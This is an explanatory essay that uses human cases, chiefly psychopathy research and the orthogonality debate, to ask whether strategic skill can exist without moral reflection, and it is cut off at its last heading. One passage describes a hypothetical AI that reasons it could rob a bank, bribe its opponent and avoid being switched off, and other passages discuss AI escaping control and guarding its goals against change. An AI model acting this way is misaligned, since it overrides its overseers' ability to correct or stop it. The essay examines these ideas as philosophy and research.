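# Human Cases of High Strategic Intelligence with Little Moral Reflection

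## The argument from human cases and the terms it needs

Some people plan well, read others accurately and mostly get what they want, but give very little thought to whether they ought to want it. The successful confidence trickster is the familiar example. Three bodies of research bear on whether skill at getting one's way can exist without moral reflection on one's aims and, if it can, how often it does. Psychologists study psychopathy, a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse and manipulativeness. Historians have written about the able administrators and officers who organised mass murder. Some evolutionary researchers argue that primates became intelligent largely through competing and allying with one another, which would tie intelligence to social manoeuvring from the start.

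AI safety researchers took up the question because, if intelligence brought moral insight and insight brought good conduct, AI systems would become less dangerous as they became more capable. Clever wrongdoers look like counterexamples. In a note at the head of a draft paper, *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the hopeful view that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality and all would be well. He wanted people who believed this to argue for it instead of taking it for granted.

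Many people assume that more intelligent agents are more moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett report nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In one study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, and were told that experts had rated its or his intelligence very high or very low. They expected both the AI and the man to be more moral when rated highly intelligent. In later studies, Myers and Everett defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at choosing actions that achieve one's goals. Participants still expected greater intelligence to bring both a better understanding of moral norms and a stronger wish to act on them. The expectation of better understanding is plausible, but clever wrongdoers cast doubt on the idea that intelligence also strengthens the wish to act morally.

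### Skill, judgement, motivation and reflection

Strategic intelligence is the ability to reach goals among other agents by planning, persuading, deceiving and forming alliances. A car dealer selling a car with a faulty gearbox uses this ability when he sizes up the buyer, mentions another customer coming at four, and offers a discount at the right moment. These skills work just as well if it never occurs to him that hiding the fault is wrong.

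Suppose the seller does recognise that hiding the gearbox problem is cheating. He has then made a moral judgement, which is classing an act as right or wrong, or permissible or not. If he sells the car anyway and feels no guilt, he lacks moral motivation, meaning that his moral judgements do not move him to act. If the judgement does move him and he owns up about the gearbox, he may still lack moral reflection, which is examining his own aims and conduct by moral reasons, with readiness to change them. He may own up because his father taught him never to lie about a car, and may never have asked whether he should be selling the same customers loans they cannot repay.

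"Little moral reflection" is ambiguous. The dealer may be unable to reflect, so that no prompting would get him to see the borrower's ruin as a reason against selling the loan. He may be able to reflect but not do it, because he is busy or because everybody else on the street sells the same loans. Or he may think it through, concede every point against himself, and carry on anyway. (Strictly, this also falls short of moral reflection, since he considers the reasons with no readiness to change.) These cases look alike from the outside, especially to the victim, but they can respond differently to prompting. A friend's question might be enough to start a man thinking if he never had before, but it would do nothing for one who has already thought about it and doesn't care.

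### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the view that intelligence brings no particular aims with it. He called it the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a position on one leaves the position on the other open. In his plainer version, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

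A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Money is usually an instrumental goal, as Dung points out in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), because people want it for what it buys. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and he sees no reason why a mind with a great deal of that skill could not devote it to counting grains of sand or making paperclips. He allows small exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build.

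Part of the support comes from David Hume, who thought that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, no discovery about morality could redirect an agent that had no relevant desire. Bostrom does not need Hume to be right, though. Moral beliefs might motivate an agent by themselves, but stronger desires might override them, or an extremely intelligent agent might never come to hold those beliefs.

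Intelligent agents can still understand ethics. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, granted that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field, could easily surpass people in moral thinking, though its designers would still choose its original motivations. So moral judgement may well improve with intelligence even if moral motivation does not. Dung uses this distinction to defend the thesis against critics such as Peter Railton, who suspects that a mind without moral concern would think worse about other things too. Dung says a superintelligence could probably reconsider its goals but might not want to change them. But Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that the thesis applies to language models at all, since they absorb human values along with human text.

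### Armstrong's human examples

Bostrom argued mostly from the concept of intelligence. Armstrong added human examples in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), the published version of his draft. He starts with scientists and mathematicians, the stereotype of highly intelligent people. Their politics ranged from Oppenheimer's on the left to von Neumann's on the right. He describes Darwin as a humanitarian, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral, and Newton as vindictive. He counts a few others as evil, including Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who mailed bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological-warfare experiments on prisoners. Armstrong claims only that such examples "hint" that high intelligence has no strong effect on ethics.

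"Hint" is about the right word for this evidence, because he picked the names to span the range, and anyone could pick such a list even if intelligence and decency were fairly closely related. Eminence in physics is also different from strategic intelligence, since a person can be brilliant at mechanics and hopeless at persuading anybody. Nor does vindictive conduct show a lack of moral reflection, since Newton may have examined his grudges at length and found them justified.

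Later, Armstrong makes greater use of human variety. Human beings have included religious saints, serial killers, "instinctive accountants" and crowds who enjoyed public executions. He argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could build one with any human goal, however bizarre, "as long as there is a single human who ever had it". A digital copy of that person's brain would have the goal straight away. He argues that other designs could plausibly have it too, because evolution has already produced minds with such goals, and designers understand human goals better than any others and would find them the easiest to put into a machine. The brain copy is by far the strongest of these supports. The argument needs only one person who had the goal, but it shows only that an AI of roughly human ability could have it. Armstrong needs a separate argument for systems far above human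 ability, and there he relies on the claim that anyone building such a system with a certain goal in mind would work hard to keep that goal from drifting.

He also notes what people will do for a salary, such as organising the logistics of genocides. This makes such people harder to use as evidence. An official who arranges deportations to win promotion may have the same final goals as any other ambitious clerk, so we will learn little from him about strange final goals, though we might still learn a good deal about strategic skill without moral reflection.

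### Does intelligence include reflecting on one's goals?

Some philosophers would say that an agent who never examines its goals lacks part of intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal, from general intelligence, the kind humans have. On their account, general intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep rethinking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

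Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But they argue that the usual argument for catastrophe from AI also has a premise about machines escaping human control, and that this premise needs general intelligence. They imagine a machine built to win at the board game Go. It works out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that it cannot win if somebody turns it off. They ask why a machine that can work this out would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. A defender of the thesis would have to hold that such an agent cannot reflect on its goals, or can but does not, or reflects on them but never revises them, or revises them but fails to act. They object that all four options conflict with the fact that human beings sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

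The word "sometimes" is consistent with the human cases, in which people apparently did not reflect on the matter that counted. The options on Müller and Cannon's list are close to the ways in which the car dealer might fail to reflect on his loans. Their example of the general doesn't help them much either. He revises a means when he gives up a battle to win the war, and a commander can be superb at that without ever asking whether the war is just.

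Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence can be read as instrumental. He grants that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, as people can, and might sometimes do so. But it would need a standard to judge one goal better than another, and its only standard is the goal it already has. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, when considering whether to care about ecosystems instead, will judge by which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will nearly always keep its goal. The exceptions are unusual cases, such as a stronger AI threatening to destroy every paperclip in reach unless it changes its goal. Häggström suggests that people change their goals more readily, partly because they have no clear view of what their final goals are, if they have any. The closest human comparison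 he offers to the paperclip maximiser is an addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose.

Häggström admits to some circularity here, because he assumes from the outset that stable final goals of this kind are possible. He would be wrong if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them, but he doubts that all three conditions hold. Human evidence could matter most for the last condition, because of the amoralist, someone who can say what morality requires and is unmoved by it.

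"Strategic intelligence" is a more practical term here than "intelligence" alone. If "intelligence" includes reflection on one's goals, then a highly intelligent person who does not reflect on them is ruled out by definition, and no biography or experiment could show otherwise.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses human cases to support a more hopeful view of AI in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He grants that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far, so he rejects what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. He argues that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to reach them.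 By his account, the Nazis who had doctorates and professorships were mostly mediocrities who resented their first-rate colleagues, and Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan were among the few exceptions.

That is weak as a measurement, if only because the regime drove Jewish scientists out, and nobody can credit their absence from its ranks to superior insight. A commenter under the forum post *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* made a different reply. Knowledge helps people with goals they already have, and most people already have some moral ones. A child who learns that theft makes the victim suffer may stop stealing. A psychopath who learns it would not. Still, Aaronson is right that "it happens" and "it happens a lot" are separate propositions, and the argument from human cases needs both of them. Set out in steps, it runs:

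1. If high strategic intelligence always brought moral reflection with it, nobody would have plenty of strategic intelligence and little moral reflection.
2. Some people do combine them. This is the existence claim.
3. So, in human beings, strategic intelligence does not guarantee moral reflection.
4. Among capable people the combination is common enough that capability alone is poor evidence of reflection. This is a frequency claim, a claim about how common the combination is among minds of a given kind.
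5. What holds of such people tells us what to expect of AI systems. This is the transfer claim.
6. So the capability of an AI system is poor evidence that it will examine its aims by moral reasons.

One good case would establish the existence claim. Good cases are hard to find because the same person must show both real skill with other people and little moral reflection. Neither high office nor a high IQ score proves that skill. Wicked conduct doesn't prove a lack of reflection, because people have done terrible things after long and sincere thought about right and wrong.

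Striking cases will not show how common the combination is, however many researchers collect. To find out, they need a defined group, a measure of both traits for everyone in it, and some idea of how people came to be in the group. Selection matters because prisons hold people whose plans failed, while biographers prefer to write about people whose plans worked, at least for a while.

Whether the lesson from human cases applies to AI depends on why some people have strategic skill but reflect little on morality. If the cause is some peculiarity of human emotion, an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to it. The lesson applies much more easily if the cause is simply that planning can serve any goal. Bostrom himself warns against relying on similarity to humans. He describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which Hannah Arendt and the comedian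 Benny Hill are close neighbours. Dung thinks that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI even if they are linked in people. The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true even if we found no clever, unreflective people, and finding some would not show that AI systems are likely to resemble them.

Much of the evidence on frequency consists of correlations. A correlation coefficient (r) runs from −1 to 1; at 0 there is no straight-line relation between two traits, and at either end one trait predicts the other exactly. A meta-analysis pools many studies of the same relation, usually giving larger ones more weight, to estimate the average r and how much the studies disagree. The orthogonality thesis does not require an r of zero. Myers and Everett note that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, which they attribute largely to deliberate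 safety training. A positive r among people would not make exceptions rare either. If strategic intelligence and moral reflection correlated at 0.3, and both followed a bell curve, about three in ten of the most strategically capable tenth of people would still be below average in moral reflection.

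## What psychopathy is and whether it is one thing

Psychopaths are the usual example of skill without conscience because the clinical definition of psychopathy includes manipulativeness and lack of remorse. But it also includes traits that would make someone a bad strategist, and some researchers doubt that the whole cluster of traits is a real condition.

### From moral insanity to a checklist

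Physicians described people with sound reasoning and bad morals long before anyone spoke of psychopaths. Cooperman recounts in *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (2026) that the American physician Benjamin Rush wrote in 1786 about people who had supposedly lost the ability to tell good from evil, which he called "anomia". In 1835 the English physician James Cowles Prichard popularized a similar idea, "moral insanity", a disorder of feeling, temper and conduct in people whose intellect seemed intact. "Moral" then covered the emotions in general, so some of his patients were melancholy or excitable but not especially wicked.

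The modern concept of psychopathy comes from the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) he described patients whose likeable manner hid a severe lack of remorse, empathy and attachment to other people. His list of typical features began with superficial charm and good intelligence and ended with failure to follow any life plan. Many of these patients threw away jobs, money and marriages for no apparent gain, so they are poor examples of strategic intelligence.

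Robert Hare, a Canadian psychologist, turned this portrait into a rating scale for prisoners, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained assessor interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores each of 20 items 0 (no evidence), 1 (some evidence) or 2 (pervasive evidence), for a total between 0 and 40. The usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30, though some researchers use 25. By common estimates, about 1% of adults and up to a quarter of prisoners would qualify. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM, does not list psychopathy as a diagnosis. Its nearest equivalent, antisocial personality disorder, is defined more by conduct than by personality and is two to three times as common as psychopathy in prisons, according to *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality* (Berg, Smith and colleagues, 2013).

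Eighteen of the 20 items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and emotional traits: glib charm, an inflated sense of self-worth, pathological lying, conning and manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness, and refusal to accept responsibility. Factor 2 covers an impulsive and antisocial way of life. Its ten items include impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off other people, a lack of realistic long-term goals, and a record of delinquency and varied crime. The other two items are promiscuity and a string of short marriages.

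Factor 1 can contribute at most 16 points and the leftover items 4. So a man who had every interpersonal and emotional trait in full, but was patient, organised and law-abiding, could not score above 20. Radecki, Maurer and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men*, classed everyone with 20 points or fewer as low in psychopathy. To reach 30, he would need at least 10 of the 20 points for Factor 2. The 178 men in their study who reached 30 averaged nearly 17 on Factor 2.

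A high PCL-R total is evidence of poor planning even without a planning test, because the checklist scores impulsivity and lack of long-term goals. A high scorer could still be a good planner, since zeros on those two items would only lower his maximum score from 40 to 36. But anyone who cites PCL-R psychopaths as proof that ruthless strategists exist is relying on a group that assessors selected partly for not planning ahead. A score of 2 for conning and manipulation means that a man habitually deceives people. It doesn't prove that he is good at it, and a prison file largely records the times he was caught.

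### Questionnaires and rival models

Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires on which people rate themselves, such as the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised. These depend less on a criminal record, so they can identify callous people who have stayed out of trouble. Berg and colleagues report that questionnaire totals correlate moderately to highly with ratings based on interviews or observers, even though psychopathic people often lie. Agreement is weaker on the Factor 1 traits, which matter most for the argument from human cases. Totals on different questionnaires correlate with one another anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, so some questionnaires measure largely different things.

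In 2009 the psychologist Christopher Patrick and his colleagues proposed a model of psychopathy with three components. Boldness is social confidence and calm under threat, meanness is callous exploitation of others, and disinhibition is poor impulse control with little foresight. Everyone has some of each, as Cockerill notes in *Bold, Mean, Disinhibited* (2026). In this model, the argument from human cases requires someone who is bold and mean but not disinhibited. Psychologists disagree about whether such "successful" psychopaths exist.

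High scorers on the PCL-R also differ considerably from one another. Berg and colleagues describe a primary type, with little fear or guilt, and a secondary type, who is anxious, impulsive and quick to anger. They add that many people show traits of both, and that psychopathy appears to be a matter of degree, with no natural cutoff at 30 or any other score. Space Daily's *Psychopathy may be two different things, not one* (2026) reports a small experiment in Rotterdam with results consistent with this account. Researchers showed disturbing pictures to 115 healthy young adults. Fearless traits were associated with attention fixed on the pictures, at least in the men, and cold traits with a weaker flinch. The effects were modest, and none of the volunteers had a diagnosis of psychopathy.

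### Larsen's case against the diagnosis

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher of science at the University of Toronto Mississauga, thinks the diagnosis has a much deeper problem than subtypes. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) argues that people diagnosed with psychopathy are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and do not reliably lack empathy or impulse control. He wants courts to stop using the diagnosis. In "There Are No Psychopaths", a 2026 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, he calls psychopathy a zombie idea, one that people keep believing after the evidence has failed. Larsen, quoted by Cooperman, says that Ted Bundy, the serial killer many people regard as the model psychopath, had delusions, misused drugs or alcohol, was socially awkward, and had a history of low self-esteem.

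In a book review, Maung (2026) calls *Psychopathy Unmasked* probably the most radical work of its kind in the recent philosophical literature. Earlier critics kept the category of psychopathy but objected to how clinicians described it. For example, the philosopher Jonathan Glover interviewed patients in a forensic psychiatric hospital and concluded that their moral outlook was more complicated than the textbooks suggested.

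*Do psychopathic persons lack empathy?* (2025), a systematic review by Larsen and three colleagues, covers 66 studies published between 1980 and 2023. The studies included 5,711 people whom assessors had rated with Hare's checklists. Some studies asked people about their own empathy, and others tested whether they could recognise the emotion in a face or a video. Of the 1,672 results reported, only 182 (about 11%) were statistically significant, which by the usual standard means that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in 20.

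The reviewers counted results instead of estimating an average effect. *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, Palo Alto University's summary for clinicians, quotes their reasons, which were that more than a third of the studies had reported their statistics incompletely and that more than a fifth of all test results were missing. A serious weakness of counting is that small studies often miss real differences. These studies averaged about 87 people. As a rough guide, a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.1 about one time in seven, and a correlation of 0.2 a little under half the time. So 11% is about what a slight deficit in empathy would produce and much too low for a large one, assuming the tests work. The proportion of nulls was also larger in high-powered studies (89%) than in low-powered ones (81%). This too favours Larsen, because high-powered studies should have found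 a real difference more often.

Ava Green, a forensic psychologist at City St George's, University of London, argues in *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong* that the tests don't work, because recognising emotion in a photograph is weak evidence of how someone treats a distressed person when there is something to gain. A person with psychopathy may have ordinary empathy and switch it off when it suits him. This is a good objection to the face-reading tests, which a skilled manipulator ought to pass. It is a weaker objection to the whole review, which also covered measures of sharing other people's feelings. Green suggests adding clinical judgement and long-term patterns of behaviour, but clinicians' judgement of who lacks empathy is part of what Larsen disputes. She also argues that clear differences between groups are hard to find because the traits are continuous, but a continuous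 trait should still produce a correlation.

Some evidence supports her view. The imprisoned men in the study by Radecki and colleagues filled in questionnaires about concern for unfortunate people and about taking others' point of view. Men with PCL-R scores of 30 or more reported less of both than men with 20 or fewer. The difference in perspective-taking was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for concern, but the difference in concern remained significant when they controlled for perspective-taking. We would expect this pattern from people who understand others well enough but care less about them. The researchers concede that self-reported empathy may not match tested empathy and that prisoners may answer to make a good impression. Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy's *Psychopathy, pain tolerance, and empathy for others in pain* (2026) describes a review of people in the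 general population that also suggests a weaker response to others' pain, including in the brain.

### Violence and the brain

The best evidence on dangerousness is *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, an umbrella review (a review of earlier meta-analyses) by Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo. It pooled 17 estimates from ten meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people. Dangerousness included reoffending, violence in institutions, self-reported aggression and aggression in laboratory tasks. The pooled correlation between psychopathy and dangerousness was 0.284. If both traits followed a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people above average in psychopathy would also be above average in dangerousness, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

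In their umbrella review, Gillespie and colleagues call psychopathy one of the strongest predictors of dangerousness among psychiatric conditions. Larsen and colleagues say that checklist scores are "at best moderately correlated" with such outcomes. The two descriptions are compatible, but Larsen's compares psychopaths only with other offenders, whereas the umbrella review also includes people from the general population. For ratings by clinicians alone, the correlation was 0.21.

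Even that correlation may come partly from the scoring. Assessors give points for juvenile delinquency and varied crimes, so a high score partly reflects past offending, and people who have offended before tend to offend again. Berg and colleagues think the scales predict later physical aggression because they include past aggression, not because of anything peculiar to psychopathy. Gillespie and colleagues had planned to compare the two factors but could not, because earlier reviews had reported them too inconsistently. Dangerousness is also poor evidence of strategic skill, because reoffending shows up in the data when the offender gets caught.

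Larsen is just as sceptical about the brain research. *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, an extract from his book, describes 38 studies of brain structure in people assessed with Hare's checklists. Of their 791 results, 64% were null, but 45 review articles on the subject reported an average of only 9% null results. This is damning for the review articles but less decisive about whether psychopathy is linked to brain structure, because chance alone should not make 36% of results significant. Larsen argues that the positive findings are inconsistent, often point in opposite directions, and may come from drug use, medication or head injuries. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), which Larsen co-wrote, likewise found mostly null relationships in one region that researchers had often linked to psychopathy.

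Radecki and colleagues scanned 804 imprisoned men, far more than most earlier studies, and measured the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Men with high psychopathy scores had a larger cortical surface, with increases in 65 of 360 regions, but no difference in cortical thickness. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect less grey matter in these men. Adjusting for years of drug and alcohol use barely changed the surface result, which answers one of Larsen's suspicions. When the researchers built a statistical model on some of the men and tested it on the rest, surface area accounted for about 8% of the variation in Factor 1 scores but could not predict Factor 2 scores.

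So Larsen probably goes too far when he says that no reliable evidence links psychopathy to brain abnormalities of any kind. But the finding gives the older theory little support, because the difference was in the opposite direction from the expected one. Cortical structure was also not related to how the men described their own empathy. Other researchers need to replicate the difference before anyone builds on it. If it holds up, it gives some reason to study the emotional and interpersonal traits separately from the impulsive ones, and some reason to doubt that psychopathy is a single condition.

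### If psychopathy is only a set of loosely related traits

If Larsen is right that there is no such condition as psychopathy, that would hardly weaken the claim that some people combine high strategic skill with little moral reflection. The claim does not depend on whether these traits belong to a syndrome.

The label would no longer be very useful, however. If charm, callousness and recklessness are only loosely related, we can infer little about whether a man feels remorse from knowing that he is reckless, and researchers have to measure each trait separately. The estimate that one adult in a hundred is a psychopath would also be useless as a figure for the frequency claim. It is already a poor one because it leaves out callous people who are careful and law-abiding.

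Cooperman concludes from Larsen's essay that if psychopathy does not exist, the people we call evil know exactly what their victims feel and still do not care, and could control their violence but choose not to. Such people would be excellent examples for the argument from human cases, but Larsen's evidence does not show that they exist. His review found little sign of a deficit in either reading other people or feeling for them. If those results are right, a high PCL-R score does not identify people who understand suffering and are indifferent to it.

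The PCL-R has no item for moral reflection. Lack of remorse comes closest, but an assessor could give the maximum score of 2 both to a prisoner who has never asked himself whether he did wrong and to one who decided, after years of thought, that his victim deserved it.

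## What people with psychopathic traits understand about right and wrong

A prisoner may show no remorse because he does not realize he did anything wrong, or because he knows he did and is not bothered. The difference matters to the argument from human cases because greater intelligence might correct a misunderstanding of morality, but would probably not help callous people who already understand it. For decades psychologists have tried to find out which explanation is right by putting moral questions to prisoners, and more recently to students and online volunteers.

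### Moral rules and conventions

Children as young as three think that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting or pulling hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Psychologists call acts like hitting moral violations and acts like talking in class conventional violations. The moral/conventional task, which the philosopher Neil Levy describes in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), tests whether people can tell the two kinds apart.

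In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this task to a small group of psychopathic offenders. Unlike the comparison group, they did not rate moral violations differently from conventional ones in seriousness, permissibility, or dependence on what an authority allowed. A popular explanation is that people without empathy never come to see a victim's suffering as a reason against an act regardless of what the authorities say.

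The details don't fit this explanation well. Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues point out in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (2012) that the psychopaths rated the moral violations normally. They were unusual only in how severely they judged the conventional ones, such as a boy wearing a skirt. If suffering meant nothing to them, we would instead expect them to treat hitting as no worse than wearing odd clothes. Prisoners who want to convince the staff that they have reformed also have a clear reason to condemn everything on the list. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser add in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010) that Blair used stories meant for children, and that psychopathic juveniles made the opposite mistake, calling most things permissible.

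In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 offenders a forced-choice version of the task, so that prisoners trying to look good could not do well by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the men did, though IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about nine times in ten, so a large deficit is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is too little evidence to infer that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

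### Sacrificing one to save five

Sacrificial dilemmas are harder to judge than most acts in the moral/conventional task. In the best-known pair, a runaway train is about to kill five people. In one version, you can save them by pulling a switch that sends the train towards one person, and in the other, by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call the switch an impersonal harm and the push a personal one. Most people accept the first and reject the second, though both kill one person and save five. Researchers label the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the moral theory that judges acts by their total consequences. If emotion stops people from pushing, psychopaths should push more often.

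Cima and colleagues gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men from outside the hospital. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more readily than personal ones, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind. In a separate stress test, cortisol, a stress hormone, rose significantly in the other men but not in the psychopaths. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can judge these dilemmas without normal emotion, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

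The title of their paper has become a slogan, but the experiment is weak support for it. A study with 14 men in one group and 23 in another would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about three times in ten. In four of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to help others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other men. The dilemmas also did not measure caring, which Cima and colleagues inferred from the men's crimes and flat emotions. To check for lying, they asked the men directly how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal. The psychopaths' scores were close to everyone else's, but answers to those questions seem even easier to fake than answers to the dilemmas.

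Koenigs and colleagues suspected that mixing types of psychopath had hidden a difference between psychopaths and other people. They tested 24 psychopathic and 24 non-psychopathic inmates of a Wisconsin prison, and divided the psychopaths by anxiety, because low anxiety is supposed to mark the primary type. The low-anxious psychopaths agreed to 58% of the personal harms, significantly more than the non-psychopaths, who agreed to 46%. The anxious psychopaths agreed to 49%. Both groups of psychopaths agreed to more of the impersonal acts than the non-psychopaths did.

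This is some evidence of unusual judgement in the men who best fit the popular picture of a psychopath, but each subgroup had only 12 members, and the two did not differ significantly when compared directly. Koenigs and colleagues did find a significant difference between the eight least anxious psychopaths and the eight most anxious, but that test treated each man's ten answers as if ten different men had given them, which overstates the evidence. The impersonal acts also included lying on a tax return to save money, and a man who says yes to that may simply be dishonest.

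Both research teams asked "Would you ...?", but a man might say he would push the stranger and still think it wrong. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) separated choice from judgment in a study of French university students, and reported the result in their title, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. So differences in answers to "would you" questions may be differences in willingness. This makes Cima's null result a little puzzling, since men who know that pushing is wrong and do not care ought to say yes more often, unless they are hiding their willingness.

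Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret. Many philosophers think it right to sacrifice one person to save five, so it would be odd to call someone morally deficient for agreeing with them, though he may have different reasons. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, found that people who gave more utilitarian answers tended to be more self-centred and more lenient about plain wrongdoing, and did not show more impartial concern for others.

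Later findings are less clear. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that the four narrower groups of traits within the PCL-R were associated with opposing decisions, so a total score could easily hide these differences. PsyPost's *Researchers observe a surprising moral tendency among impulsive psychopaths* reports that psychopathic patients made no more utilitarian choices than a control group, and that the more severely psychopathic patients were more likely to refuse the sacrifice.

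### Accidents and frightened victims

*Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) used 48 stories to separate what a person intends from what happens. In one, Grace puts white powder from a container labelled "sugar" into her friend's coffee, but the powder is poison and the friend dies. In another version, the container is labelled "toxic" and Grace believes the label, but the powder is sugar.

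Twenty psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic inmates rated acts in a set of stories from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (acceptable). The groups gave almost identical ratings to deliberate harm (1.37 and 1.40) and to failed attempts (2.40 and 2.41). They differed only on accidents, which the psychopaths rated as more acceptable (4.63) than the other inmates did (3.84). Young and colleagues had predicted this difference. They think most people react emotionally to the victim's death even when nobody meant any harm, and that psychopaths react less strongly. The difference was barely statistically significant across participants, although it appeared in 37 of the 48 stories.

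The psychopaths may have judged the accidents correctly. Grace had no reason to doubt the label, and a careful moral philosopher might well give her a 7. Judging attempted harm well requires looking past the harmless outcome to the intention, and the psychopaths did this as well as everybody else. The experiment is better evidence that they react less to other people's misfortunes than that they misunderstand morality.

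A similar gap may exist for fear. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) reports three small studies. The first asked 40 people whether it would be acceptable to say things like "You better watch your back" to another person. People with more psychopathic traits found frightening remarks more acceptable (r = 0.35), but psychopathy was not significantly related to scores on a questionnaire about the moral importance of harm. The paper also repeats a psychopathic sex offender's explanation of why he had felt nothing for his victims. He said he could tell they were frightened but didn't understand it, because he had been frightened himself and had not found it unpleasant.

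If he was sincere, he was missing something morally relevant that no general lesson about right and wrong would teach him. The samples are too small to show how common this is, but they suggest that a man can know threats are against the rules and still have a poor idea of what is bad about them.

### Giving reasons

Other researchers score people on the reasons they give for their moral judgments. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning develops in stages, from avoiding punishment, through concern for other people's intentions and for authority, to general principles such as human rights. In his most famous problem, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. People score low if they reason that he might go to jail and high if they reason that life matters more than property, regardless of whether they think he should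 steal the drug. The Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire version, asks people to rank ready-made reasons.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies of sacrificial dilemmas and Kohlberg-type tests, with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated with unusual answers at 0.16 on the dilemmas and 0.10 on the tests of reasoning, though the correlation for reasoning was not statistically significant on its own. At 0.16, about 55 of every 100 people above average in psychopathy would also be above average in giving unusual dilemma answers, if both followed a bell curve.

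Even these figures may be too high. The published studies averaged 0.18 and the unpublished ones 0.03, as we would expect if researchers tended not to publish null results, although the gap fell just short of statistical significance. Marshall and colleagues also counted utilitarian answers as atypical, so the 0.16 includes people who would sacrifice one person to save five on principle. But individual results ranged from −0.41 to 0.67, too widely for chance alone to explain, and an average near zero could hide real deficits in some groups. Young offenders may be one such group. SPSP's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?* describes a broader range of abnormalities in their moral reasoning than adults with psychopathic traits show, and suggests that the adults may have matured or may just have learned to give acceptable answers.

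Selfish and manipulative traits may be more closely related to moral reasoning than psychopathy as a whole. Marshall, Watts and colleagues (2017), in *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment*, gave the Defining Issues Test to 191 American students. Those who described themselves as more selfish, uncaring and manipulative gave less weight to moral principles (r = −0.29) and more to personal interest. Adjusting for verbal intelligence hardly changed this, so the result was not simply due to weaker reading ability. But a low score on this test need not mean poor understanding, because a student who ranks the risk of jail above human life may still know which reason a teacher would prefer.

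### How much morality matters to them

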